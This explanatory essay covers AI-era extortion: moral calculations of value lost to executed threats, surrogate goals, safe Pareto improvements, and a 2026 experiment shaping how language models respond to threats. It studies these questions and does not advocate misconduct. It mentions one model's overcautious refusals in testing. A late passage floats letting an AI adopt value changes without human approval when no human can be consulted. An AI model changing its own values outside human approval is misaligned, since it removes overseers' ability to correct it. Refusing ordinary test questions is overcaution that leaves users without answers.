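People who disagree about the best kind of life may still all regard torture as terrible, and a threatener who shares that view would be reluctant to carry out a threat to cause such suffering. The danger is greater from agents with no aversion to suffering, such as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. These agents may have shared no values with Bob to begin with, so the danger from them doesn't depend on abundance eroding common ground.

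## How much value is lost on different moral views

The threat share is a share of resources, so people who agree on it can still disagree about how much value executed threats would destroy. In a note to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that 1% of all resources goes to executed threats of the worst possible kind. If bads and goods weigh the same, as they do in classical utilitarianism, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future's value is negative.

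To see why, give the value 1 to a future that uses every resource as well as possible. If a share *f* goes to executed threats instead, the other resources produce 1 − *f*. The harm then subtracts *f* multiplied by the harm ratio *k*:

*V* = (1 − *f*) − *kf*

With *f* at 1% and *k* at 1, *V* is 0.98. One point disappears because 1% of resources no longer does any good, and another because it does harm. With *k* at 100, the harm subtracts 1 from 0.99, which leaves −0.01. The good and the harm cancel out at the break-even share:

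*f* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

| Harm ratio *k* | Value at a threat share of 1% | Threat share that halves the value | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |

In draft work that allows for uncertainty about morality, MacAskill estimates that bads should weigh about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. If harm is as easy to produce as good, a threat share of 1% would reduce the future's value by between 5% and 11%. That is a serious loss, but the future would still be very good.

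### When other resources achieve less than they could

The break-even shares above assume that agents use all their other resources perfectly. Suppose instead that those resources achieve only a fraction *m* of their potential (this *m* is unrelated to the one in earlier formulas). The value of the future is then *m*(1 − *f*) − *kf*, and the break-even share falls to

*f* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

This illustrative extension doesn't come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. If *m* is 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range for the expected value of a surviving future, the break-even share is about 9% when *k* is 1, about 1% when *k* is 10 and about 0.1% when *k* is 100. These shares are lower than in a better future because there is less good to outweigh the same damage from threats.

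A low *m* may be normal. In a toy model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. If *m* is 0.03 and *k* is 1, a threat share of 3% would cancel all the good.

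### Threats short of the worst case

These calculations also assume that every executed threat does as much harm as the resources used to carry it out allow. Real threats might do much less, because a threatener only needs to make refusing look worse than complying, and what it threatens depends on what the target hates. Suppose a target believes that people should leave distant galaxies untouched, and a threatener carries out a threat to fill one with machinery that feels nothing. On a moral view that is indifferent to machinery, the only loss is whatever good the galaxy could have held.

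If nine-tenths of the resources spent on executed threats were merely wasted like this, and the other tenth did the worst possible harm at a ratio of 100, the average ratio would be 10. A threat share of 1% would then leave the future with a value of 0.89 instead of −0.01.

But threateners want as much leverage as possible for the resources they risk, so they have reason to look for outcomes that the target hates most and that take few resources to produce. If the target cares above all about extreme suffering, carrying out the threat may come close to the worst case.

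### Counting goods and bads together or separately

The formula for *V* assumes linear values. If values are satiable, so that there is a limit to how good the future can be, it matters whether we subtract the bads from the goods before or after applying the limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad with one containing 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose that *x* units of good have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1, and that *x* units of bad have a value of −*x*/(*x* + 1).

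| Future | Value counting together | Value counting separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If we count good and bad together, we subtract the 1 unit of bad from the 10 units of good, which leaves 9 units with a value of 0.9. If we count them separately, the 10 units of good are worth 0.91 and the 1 unit of bad takes away 0.5, for a total of 0.41. The two methods therefore rank the futures differently.

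On a cosmic scale, the gap becomes enormous. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit. A civilisation that fills all 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach gets almost all the way. But if it devotes the equivalent of just one star to bads, and we count separately, those bads cancel half the value. With world wealth at $400 trillion, an equally small share today would be about four millionths of a cent. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give less than a ten-millionth of a cent, apparently a slip for a ten-millionth of a dollar.)

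An early settlement is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. Even if executed threats never spread beyond the solar system, filling it with suffering would, on separate counting, deduct half of all the value humanity could ever achieve, and no amount of later good could make up for it.

### What happens on each view

Forethought considers the main types of moral view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources. It asks whether moral trade would still lead to a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. The last column below adds illustrative scores, which assume that executed threats use 1% of resources and that the rest are used perfectly. In that column, "heavily" means a harm ratio of 100.

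| Moral view | Forethought's assessment | Score at a 1% threat share |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, counted together, bads don't weigh heavily | Mostly-great future likely | Nearly 1 |
| Upper limit, counted together, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely | Below 0 |
| Upper limit, counted separately, lower limit at least as far from zero | At most zero overall | About 0 if the limits match |
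| Upper limit, counted separately, no lower limit or a much deeper one | Probably worse than nothing | Far below 0 |
| No upper limit, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain | 0.98 |
| No upper limit, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely | −0.01 |

Someone who holds the first view might think that losing 2% of the future's value hardly matters if the future contains far more than anyone needs. On the second view, the losses are so large that the future has negative overall value.

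On the third view, good and harm both reach their limits, because even 1% of the universe is a vast amount. A paradise across millions of galaxies and a hell across a few thousand would each be close to its limit, so they would cancel out. On the fourth view, only good has a limit, so the hell keeps getting worse as it grows. The total amount of harm then matters more than the threat share, and the future may get worse even as the share shrinks if the harm keeps growing.

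On the fifth view, the result is uncertain mainly because of the conflict between linear values described earlier. A score of 0.98 requires people with the right values to control nearly everything, and trade may not give them that much control. On the sixth view, these people face the same problem, and threats also destroy much of the value they do achieve.

How heavily bads must weigh against goods to lower the future's value much depends on the threat share. With a harm ratio of 10 and a threat share of 1%, a view that combines goods and bads into one total, and puts an upper limit on its value, would still give the future a score of nearly 1. The score would stay there until the threat share came very close to 9%, and then drop below the value of extinction.

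### Which way of counting is more plausible

That sudden drop is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that we should count goods and bads together. If a future contained a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it from no better than extinction into a mostly-great future. They find it strange that such a tiny change could make so much difference.

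Counting separately also has problems, particularly if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In a world already close to that limit, creating any amount of extra suffering could be worthwhile if it also produced a little good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is totally wrong. They conclude that separate counting with no lower limit is perhaps the least implausible view that sets an upper limit. It is also the view on which executed threats do the most damage.

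All these views apply the limit to what humanity adds to the universe. If it applied to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution would be too small for the limit to make much difference. Value would then be nearly linear in practice, and the last two rows of the table would apply.

Limiting only the value of humanity's contribution can favour one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This odd result makes the more forgiving rows of the table harder to defend, but it doesn't show that linear values are correct. As described earlier, linear values favour long-shot gambles over a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which can seem just as hard to accept.

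### What could make the harm ratio large

On a linear view, the harm ratio is the product of two factors. The first is moral weight, or how bad a unit of suffering is compared with how good a unit of happiness is. The second is how many units of suffering the same resources can produce compared with units of happiness. If a unit of suffering weighs 10 times as much and the same resources can produce 10 times as many units of it, the ratio is 100, even though neither factor is extreme.

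Knutsson (2017) examines an argument by Carl Shulman that a given amount of pleasure should take as much energy to produce as the same amount of pain. Shulman imagines computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. He sees no reason for either to be more efficient, so by default he expects them to be equally efficient. If he is right, only a difference in moral weight could push the harm ratio far from 1.

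Knutsson objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. It is just as unclear whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride. One proposed unit is the smallest change someone can notice, but a machine might register huge numbers of these changes in pain without suffering very severely in any sense that matters morally. Even if the running costs were equal, hardware that produces pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

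Knutsson's objection implies that the harm ratio may not be measurable. Two people can also agree on a ratio of 100 for different reasons, one because they think suffering matters more and the other because they think it takes few resources to create. New technology could change the second person's estimate but not the first person's moral view.

### Is value complex and disvalue simple?

Another argument for a large harm ratio is that good futures require many more conditions than bad ones. Many longtermists think a valuable life requires some combination of happiness, friendship, knowledge, freedom and contact with reality, and would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. Creating everything they value might take many orders of magnitude more resources than creating simple pleasure.

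Disvalue doesn't seem to need such a combination. The philosopher Thomas Hurka contrasts a world of only intense, mindless pleasure with one of only intense physical pain. The world of pleasure may be good, but surely not very good, whereas the world of pain is very bad. Pain can be terrible on its own, though loneliness or humiliation can make it worse.

If this is right, a threatener could create great disvalue without understanding much about what makes life good. Most futures would also probably fall well short of the best, because they would lack at least one essential ingredient. Threats could then do more harm per unit of resources, and there could be less good to offset that harm.

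Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter, can reject the premise because happiness may be just as simple as suffering. People who think value is complex could still hold that enough simple pleasure makes up for simple pain. If so, a civilisation could offset some of the harm using few resources. Even if disvalue can arise easily, it doesn't follow that anyone will choose to create it.

### Does suffering weigh more than happiness?

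Classical utilitarians give equal amounts of suffering and happiness equal weight. Weak negative utilitarians give suffering more weight, but think enough happiness can outweigh it. Others think no amount of happiness could outweigh the worst suffering.

The philosopher Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument for this last position. Roughly, it has two main premises:

- Some number of lives full of terrible suffering is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living.
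- Adding happy lives, however many and however happy, makes the world worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them.

The slightly bad lives can therefore outweigh any number of happy ones, and the terrible lives are worse still. With some further assumptions about how to compare populations, this implies that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for severe enough suffering. Mogensen considers whether to accept this conclusion and what rejecting it would commit us to. If we accept it, no harm ratio is large enough to describe such suffering. If executed threats created enough of it, the future would be bad overall, however small the threat share.

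Another argument against the view that happiness and suffering simply add up is that it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Under this conclusion, a world of only very happy people can be worse than a world where a great many people endure nothing but torment, as long as the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The future could resemble the second world if a few agents carried out terrible threats while everyone else lived fairly well.

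Views that focus on suffering have troubling implications too. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, discusses philosopher Johan Gustafsson's Bliss versus Torture case. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If only the total amount of suffering matters, enough pinpricks add up to more than the torture, so the second outcome is better. The Center replies that classical utilitarianism has worse implications in similar cases. It favours giving overriding importance to extreme suffering, which would avoid the problem because a pinprick isn't extreme.

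People also disagree about whether suffering is naturally more intense than happiness. Supporters of symmetry suggest that evolution made suffering more intense in animals, perhaps because an animal that could easily reach lasting bliss would stop trying to survive. Future minds could be designed without that restriction. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness that came with epilepsy. They doubt he would have made the trade, but think other kinds of minds might have far better experiences than any human has had.

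The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that people may be motivated mainly by a wish to relieve needs and discomforts. If so, there may be no happiness beyond complete contentment that could match the worst suffering. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, rejects the claim that extreme suffering is inherently stronger than extreme happiness. It argues instead that the two can't be compared, but that preventing suffering has moral priority. On this view, discovering new heights of happiness wouldn't make executed threats any less important.

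### Allowing for several moral views at once

If someone is unsure which view is correct and averages across them, the result depends heavily on how they put the views on the same scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely views. On all three, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the view with no limits on value and on the view that limits both how good and how bad things can get, but −10,000 on the view that limits only how good things can get.

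Taken at face value, these scores give the worst future an average of −3,334, so a chance of about 1 in 3,300 that it will happen is enough to cancel out an otherwise certain best future. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find this method implausible, because views that set no limit on value would lose influence whenever astronomers discovered that more of the universe was within reach.

One method they find more plausible compares the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the one with only an upper limit agree on every choice that involves only bads, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. The first view's scores must then be 10,000 times larger, which gives the best future an average of 3,334 and the worst an average of −6,667. On these numbers, a one-in-three chance of the worst future would cancel out a two-in-three chance of the best.

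## Whether threats can be prevented or made harmless

Laws and alliances could reduce the harm from threats by making threats rarer. Most recent research instead aims to make the threatened act harmless if it is carried out, while leaving agents free to threaten and refuse one another.

### Surrogate goals

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides how to respond to such threats. He gives it a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what he cares about. The agent should treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her running the advertisements.

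Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The new threat would cost her just as much to carry out and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob's business is unharmed.

The button example illustrates how much this could save. Suppose each target has an agent that responds to a threat to burn $500, the cost of pressing the button, as it would to a threat to press the button. Suppose also that 30% of these agents refuse to pay $1,000, as before.

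| Alice threatens to | Her average gain | Target's average loss | Average amount destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | $550 | $3,700 | $3,150 |
| Burn $500 | $550 | $700 | $150 |

The targets still lose $700 on average because most of them pay. A surrogate goal doesn't reduce concessions, so extortion remains profitable. It also doesn't change the threat share, since Alice uses the same resources when a target refuses. It only lowers the harm ratio. With a threat share of 1% and a harm ratio of 100, the future had a value of −0.01. If surrogate goals deflected every threat to something harmless, its value would be 0.99.

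A surrogate goal can only replace harm that the threatener does not want for its own sake. It would not have helped Finland in 1939, because Stalin wanted the land itself and not just a way to put pressure on the Finns.

### What a surrogate goal requires

Four conditions have to hold in the advertising example:

- Burning the money costs Alice as much as the advertisements would.
- Bob's agent gives in to both threats equally often.
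- Alice believes that it does.
- She can't do better by threatening to run the advertisements, or by threatening both at once.

If the agent treats the two threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could create one by having his agent give in slightly less often to threats of advertising. But if Alice never learns about the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse some threats it would otherwise have given in to, and she will run the advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for the threatener to carry out. If burning $450 put as much pressure on targets as the $500 button, and 30% of them refused, Alice would save an average of $15 per threat by switching to the harmless one.

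Baumann adds that the new goal shouldn't distract the agent from its other work. His example is someone who comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Nobody makes such spheres by accident, so the goal matters only when somebody uses it for a threat. The new goal also has to be separate from the original one. If a person who feared being killed adopted the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would target both goals.

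A threatener who wants to apply more pressure might still threaten the sphere and the person's life together. Baumann therefore suggests a goal with no upper limit, such as one under which larger spheres are worse. The threatener could then apply more pressure by threatening a larger sphere.

Baumann worries that if a surrogate goal makes life harder for threateners, they might punish the person who adopts it to deter others from doing the same. The punishment would target what that person originally cared about. For the same reason, he suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, such as a commitment never to give in, because any punishment for those measures might then target the surrogate too. But he also warns against making threats more attractive, and the balance is hard to maintain. For example, advances in mining could make platinum spheres cheap while the cost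 of the original threat stayed the same.

Baumann also considers a bolder version in which the agent tries to prevent something its owner would like, so that carrying out the threat would do good. He thinks this version is particularly fragile, because the agent would have to welcome the good outcome when no one is threatening it.

The agent also has to keep its new goal. Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, argued that the modified agent would want to change again, because once it really cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or delete it to avoid threats against it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously.

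### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises the idea. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have played the original game, so they don't have to predict how their dispute would have ended.

In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Each cell of the table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

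| Aliceland / Bobbesia | Army, demand | Army, no demand | No army, demand | No army, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, no demand | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, no demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each loses 3.

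Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts whose judgement it trusts. Before the commissions meet, the parliaments change their instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat the outcome in which both demand the desert as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face this game:

| Aliceland / Bobbesia | Demand | No demand |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
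| No demand | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the first table, so the commissions should bargain as they would have with armies. But when both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1. The other payoffs are unchanged.

The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would clash. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country makes its demand a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one of every 16 disputes. If the commissions clashed that often, the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

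The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia would keep its own and take the desert.

Not every game allows an improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make such improvements possible in more games by letting players commit to what they will do for each combination of labels and then choose their labels. In their version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving alone, 3 if both swerve and −9 if both go straight and crash. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8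 and the second 0. No sensible driver would concede, since swerving is always better.

A concession produces a total of 8, which the drivers can share. If the first driver picks the label "straight" and the second picks "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to the second, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both pick "swerve", they get 4 each. If both pick "straight", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2 instead of −9. In every case, each driver gets half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic structure is the same and nobody does worse.

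Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated games and found that allowing payments like these made safe improvements substantially more common, and larger, than earlier methods did. Random games are a poor guide to how often real disputes would allow a safe improvement, but the result makes it less likely that the desert example is a rare special case.

### When agents would agree to one

Parties may not want to adopt an improvement even if they would all benefit from adopting it together. Each might fear that its willingness to soften a conflict will encourage the others to bargain harder, whether or not those others adopt the improvement. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

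In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which each party would want to take part. They consider players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must choose one of three meeting slots. The first assistant's employer gets a payoff of 3 from the first slot and 1 from the second, and the other employer gets the reverse. Both get 1 from the third slot and nothing if the assistants fail to agree. If each assistant is confident that the other will yield, each insists on its employer's favourite slot and no meeting takes place.

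The proposed solution is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If they would clash and both programs accept the same improvement, which here could be the third slot, they adopt it. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player expects to lose nothing by switching to some program of this type, as long as the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This holds even if the players have mistaken beliefs about each other.

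To avoid disagreement about which improvement to use, each program can name a set of acceptable outcomes and adjust it to the other program. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, each player will be willing to move at least to the outcome where everyone gets the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient agreement, which is 1 each in the meeting example. Offering this much is safe because the other side gets no more than it would by conceding completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness.

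The guarantee is stronger in some disputes than in others. If Alice can demand only $1,000, Bob's worst efficient outcome is to pay and keep $9,000, so the guarantee protects most of his money. If she can demand everything he owns, it protects none of his money. But someone who hates suffering might much rather lose everything than see Alice carry out her threat, and so would still benefit greatly from the guarantee.

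The softened conflict could also be far from peaceful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Programs that renegotiate might settle on a fallback in which both agents try to seize control but nobody uses the device.

These results assume that each program can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, and that the programs commit independently. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which DiGiovanni posted in April 2026, reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need independent commitments. It also points out that the program that names sets of outcomes currently offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites others to exploit it. To prevent this,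 the program would have to make the offer only if the other side doesn't bargain harder.

### A test with language models

All this work was theoretical until *Implementing surrogate goals*, published in April 2026, reported the first experiments. The researchers wanted a language model to respond to threats of burning money exactly as it already responded to ordinary threats.

They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. It threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In a second version, it threatens instead to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

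The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text.
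- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

Each step of the three-step procedure takes place in a separate conversation, so when the model decides whether to give in, that conversation contains only an ordinary threat. If the conversation also showed that the real threat was harmless, the model might be less likely to give in, and the surrogate goal would fail.

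The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. Fine-tuning matched the intended behaviour best, and the three-step procedure did almost as well. Simple prompting did much worse with every model tested.

They also tested whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour where it shouldn't, using 1,216 scenarios in which burning money had nothing to do with a threat. For example, an agent told to prevent the burning of money might campaign against an artwork that involves burning banknotes.

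| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not have this effect on the similarly capable GPT-4. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

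The one clear failure was that GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. This may be weak evidence about current systems, since the models date from 2023 and early 2024 and much more capable ones have replaced them.

The experiment's omissions matter more than the age of the models. It tested only how the target responds to threats. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make, so the results don't show whether threats would shift to the surrogate goal. The model could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

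The researchers also had to shape the behaviour they were copying. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final prompts corrected both tendencies.

### Would threateners switch?

A threatener may know something that makes the original threat more attractive to it than the target realizes. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests allowing for this by making the surrogate threat easier to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models the problem mathematically, focusing on what only the threatener knows about the drawbacks of carrying out a threat, including damage to its reputation and the reactions of others.

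A simpler calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the actual cost of pressing the button varies among threateners, with every amount from $400 to $600 equally likely. Targets can't tell what the cost is for the threatener they face. Each threatener makes whichever threat would cost it less to carry out, 30% of targets refuse, and both threats are equally persuasive.

| Cost of the surrogate threat | Threats deflected | Target's average loss from the button | Refusal rate below which the surrogate threat pays |
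|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | $1,500 | 67% |
| $450 | 75% | $750 | 69% |
| $400 | 100% | $0 | 71% |

Reducing the resources that a surrogate threat requires prevents more harm but makes extortion profitable in slightly more cases. When the harm would be vastly worse than the concession, as with threats to create suffering, a target has good reason to make a large reduction. The calculation assumes that the target knows the range of resources that threats could require. Otherwise, the target could not be sure that any reduction was large enough.

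A surrogate goal also works only if threateners believe the agent has it. Baumann notes that we usually learn what agents value by watching what they do. For example, we infer that someone who avoids danger wants to live. But a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect everyday behaviour, so threateners can't infer it this way. The agent could demonstrate the goal by spending resources on it, but that would be wasteful. Like any potential target, the agent also has a reason to hide what it values.

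Baumann replies that AI systems might be built so that others can inspect their goals, or might have a surrogate goal from the start. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the event, which may be easier to arrange than full inspection. If Alice doesn't believe in Bob's surrogate goal, she will make the same threat she would have made anyway. Bob then loses nothing by trying, as long as his agent responds to that threat as it would have without the surrogate goal.

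### Would threats become more common?

Harmless threats might be easier to make. Death threats are illegal, but no law forbids making a platinum sphere, and onlookers who would punish a killer may not care if someone makes a sphere. If the surrogate removes these deterrents, threats that were previously too risky become profitable. Targets would give in more often, although they would suffer less harm.

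The target's behaviour could change as well. If Bob knows that a refusal won't harm him, he may want his agent to refuse more often. Suppose his agent and others like it start refusing 70% of surrogate threats, but still refuse only 30% of threats to press the button. Alice would now lose an average of $50 by threatening to burn money, but would still gain an average of $550 by threatening to press the button, so she would go back to doing that.

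If surrogate goals have made conflict less harmful and companies keep whichever AI agents bring in the most money, agents that refuse to give in to threats more often will gradually replace the others, even if nobody intends this. Threateners who notice the trend will trust surrogate goals less.

The Center's agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda considers two requirements that might prevent this. One is that an agent bargain as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement. The stricter one is that it bargain as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. The agenda connects the stricter requirement with objections Vojta Kovařík raised in 2021.

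Suppose Bob's agent would refuse 30% of threats if it had no surrogate goal. With one, it expects most threats to be harmless, so it refuses 50% of all threats, including those from people who ignore surrogates. It meets the weaker requirement because it treats both groups alike. But it breaks the stricter one, and people who ignore surrogates now carry out real threats against it 50% of the time instead of 30%. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to meet the stricter requirement.

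One possible safeguard is for Bob to hand over all his bargaining decisions to an agent that really cares about the surrogate goal. Such an agent has something to lose by refusing, so it has no reason to be reckless. Others would only need to check its goals, not how it would have behaved in a world without surrogates. This works only if Bob does it before he commits to any demands, because he would make those commitments knowing that he wouldn't suffer if they failed.

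### Keeping the option open

The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that this is not overwhelmingly likely. One reason it does not leave the problem to future systems is that an early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a crude commitment that rules these improvements out.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

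The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. It also wants to identify which early decisions would close off safe improvements, so it can show AI companies easy ways to avoid them. It is preparing to hand over some of the theoretical research to AI assistants, though it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. The Center has kept the plan modest because it worries that broader interventions might backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have helped.

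### Banning threats

Surrogate goals leave extortion profitable, whereas an effective law against it could prevent both the harm and the payments. Prosecution probably helps keep extortion rare today. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks how future societies could keep punishing it, especially once powerful AI has changed their circumstances.

A law against threats would first have to define them. Workers who threaten to strike commit to doing something costly, which they would otherwise avoid, if their demands are not met, and many countries protect their right to do so. A supplier who threatens to stop deliveries unless the price rises may be bargaining hard or exploiting a customer who has no alternative. The usual test is what each party would have done otherwise, but people can manipulate it. If the law permits payments to end an existing practice, Alice could open a cruel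 farm, run it for a year and then offer to close it for a fee.

Courts could instead consider her motive by asking whether she would have opened the farm if nobody had minded. With humans, they can seldom be sure. They might do better with AI systems whose reasoning they could inspect, but Alice could then build a system that sincerely wanted to run the farm.

A ban on threats also needs an exception for its own enforcement, since a state deters extortion by threatening to punish it. Parties who disagree about who the aggressor is will disagree about whose threats should be exempt.

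The button example suggests why Forethought doubts that all sides would accept a ban. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the button is worth $4,750 to Alice, so she would want at least that much to give it up, and paying her to sign would be another way of giving in.

She might agree if the parties negotiated before anyone knew who would own a button. At a refusal rate of 30%, each threat gains the threatener $550 and costs the target $3,700. Someone equally likely to be the threatener or the target would lose $1,575 on average, and so should welcome a ban. This is a reason to settle the rules before power becomes unequal. The agreement would still have to hold once one party discovers that it has the only button.

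Baumann also asks whether societies could block the payments instead. A bank might check whether a customer is being threatened before transferring money. If Alice can't collect, she has no reason to threaten Bob. But once she has threatened him, both want the payment to go through, so they would try to disguise it as an ordinary sale. If Alice had already bound herself to carry out the threat, blocking the payment would also leave Bob facing the harm.

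### How much prevention is worth

Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this takes considerable resources, because most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to them. If the remaining resources do as much good as possible, the largest share of resources worth using to prevent all threats equals the share of the future's value that the threats would have destroyed.

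With a threat share of 1% and a harm ratio of 10, a perfect system would be better than doing nothing if it used up less than 11% of all resources. With a harm ratio of 100, it would be better even if it used up nearly all of them. A system that stopped half the threats would be worth half as much, and one that somebody could use to control others might be worse than none.

### Leaving defence to others

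Even parties who all want protection from extortion may fail to provide it. Collective defence is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Suppose ten parties can each pay $100 towards policing extortion, and each contribution prevents $300 in losses that would have fallen equally on all ten. If everyone pays, each party gains $200. But a party gets back only $30 from its own contribution, so it would be $70 better off letting the other nine pay.

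Punishing threateners raises the same problem. Each onlooker would like Alice to face retaliation but would rather someone else took on the expense and risk. Refusing to pay also helps deter threats, but the target alone may suffer for it, as the American hostages did.

The parties could make their contributions conditional, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did with their instructions. If each commits to contribute only if all the others do, nobody can gain by refusing to contribute. This is practical for a handful of powers, but among thousands, a single careless or hostile party could make the arrangement fail. A rule that tolerated a few absentees would be more robust, but it would give each party a reason not to contribute.

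Surrogate goals largely avoid this difficulty, because Bob benefits from having one even if nobody else does. But they need some coordination when several people care about the same thing. Baumann imagines a person whose relatives also want that person to live. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one relative, so a threatener may prefer the death threat.

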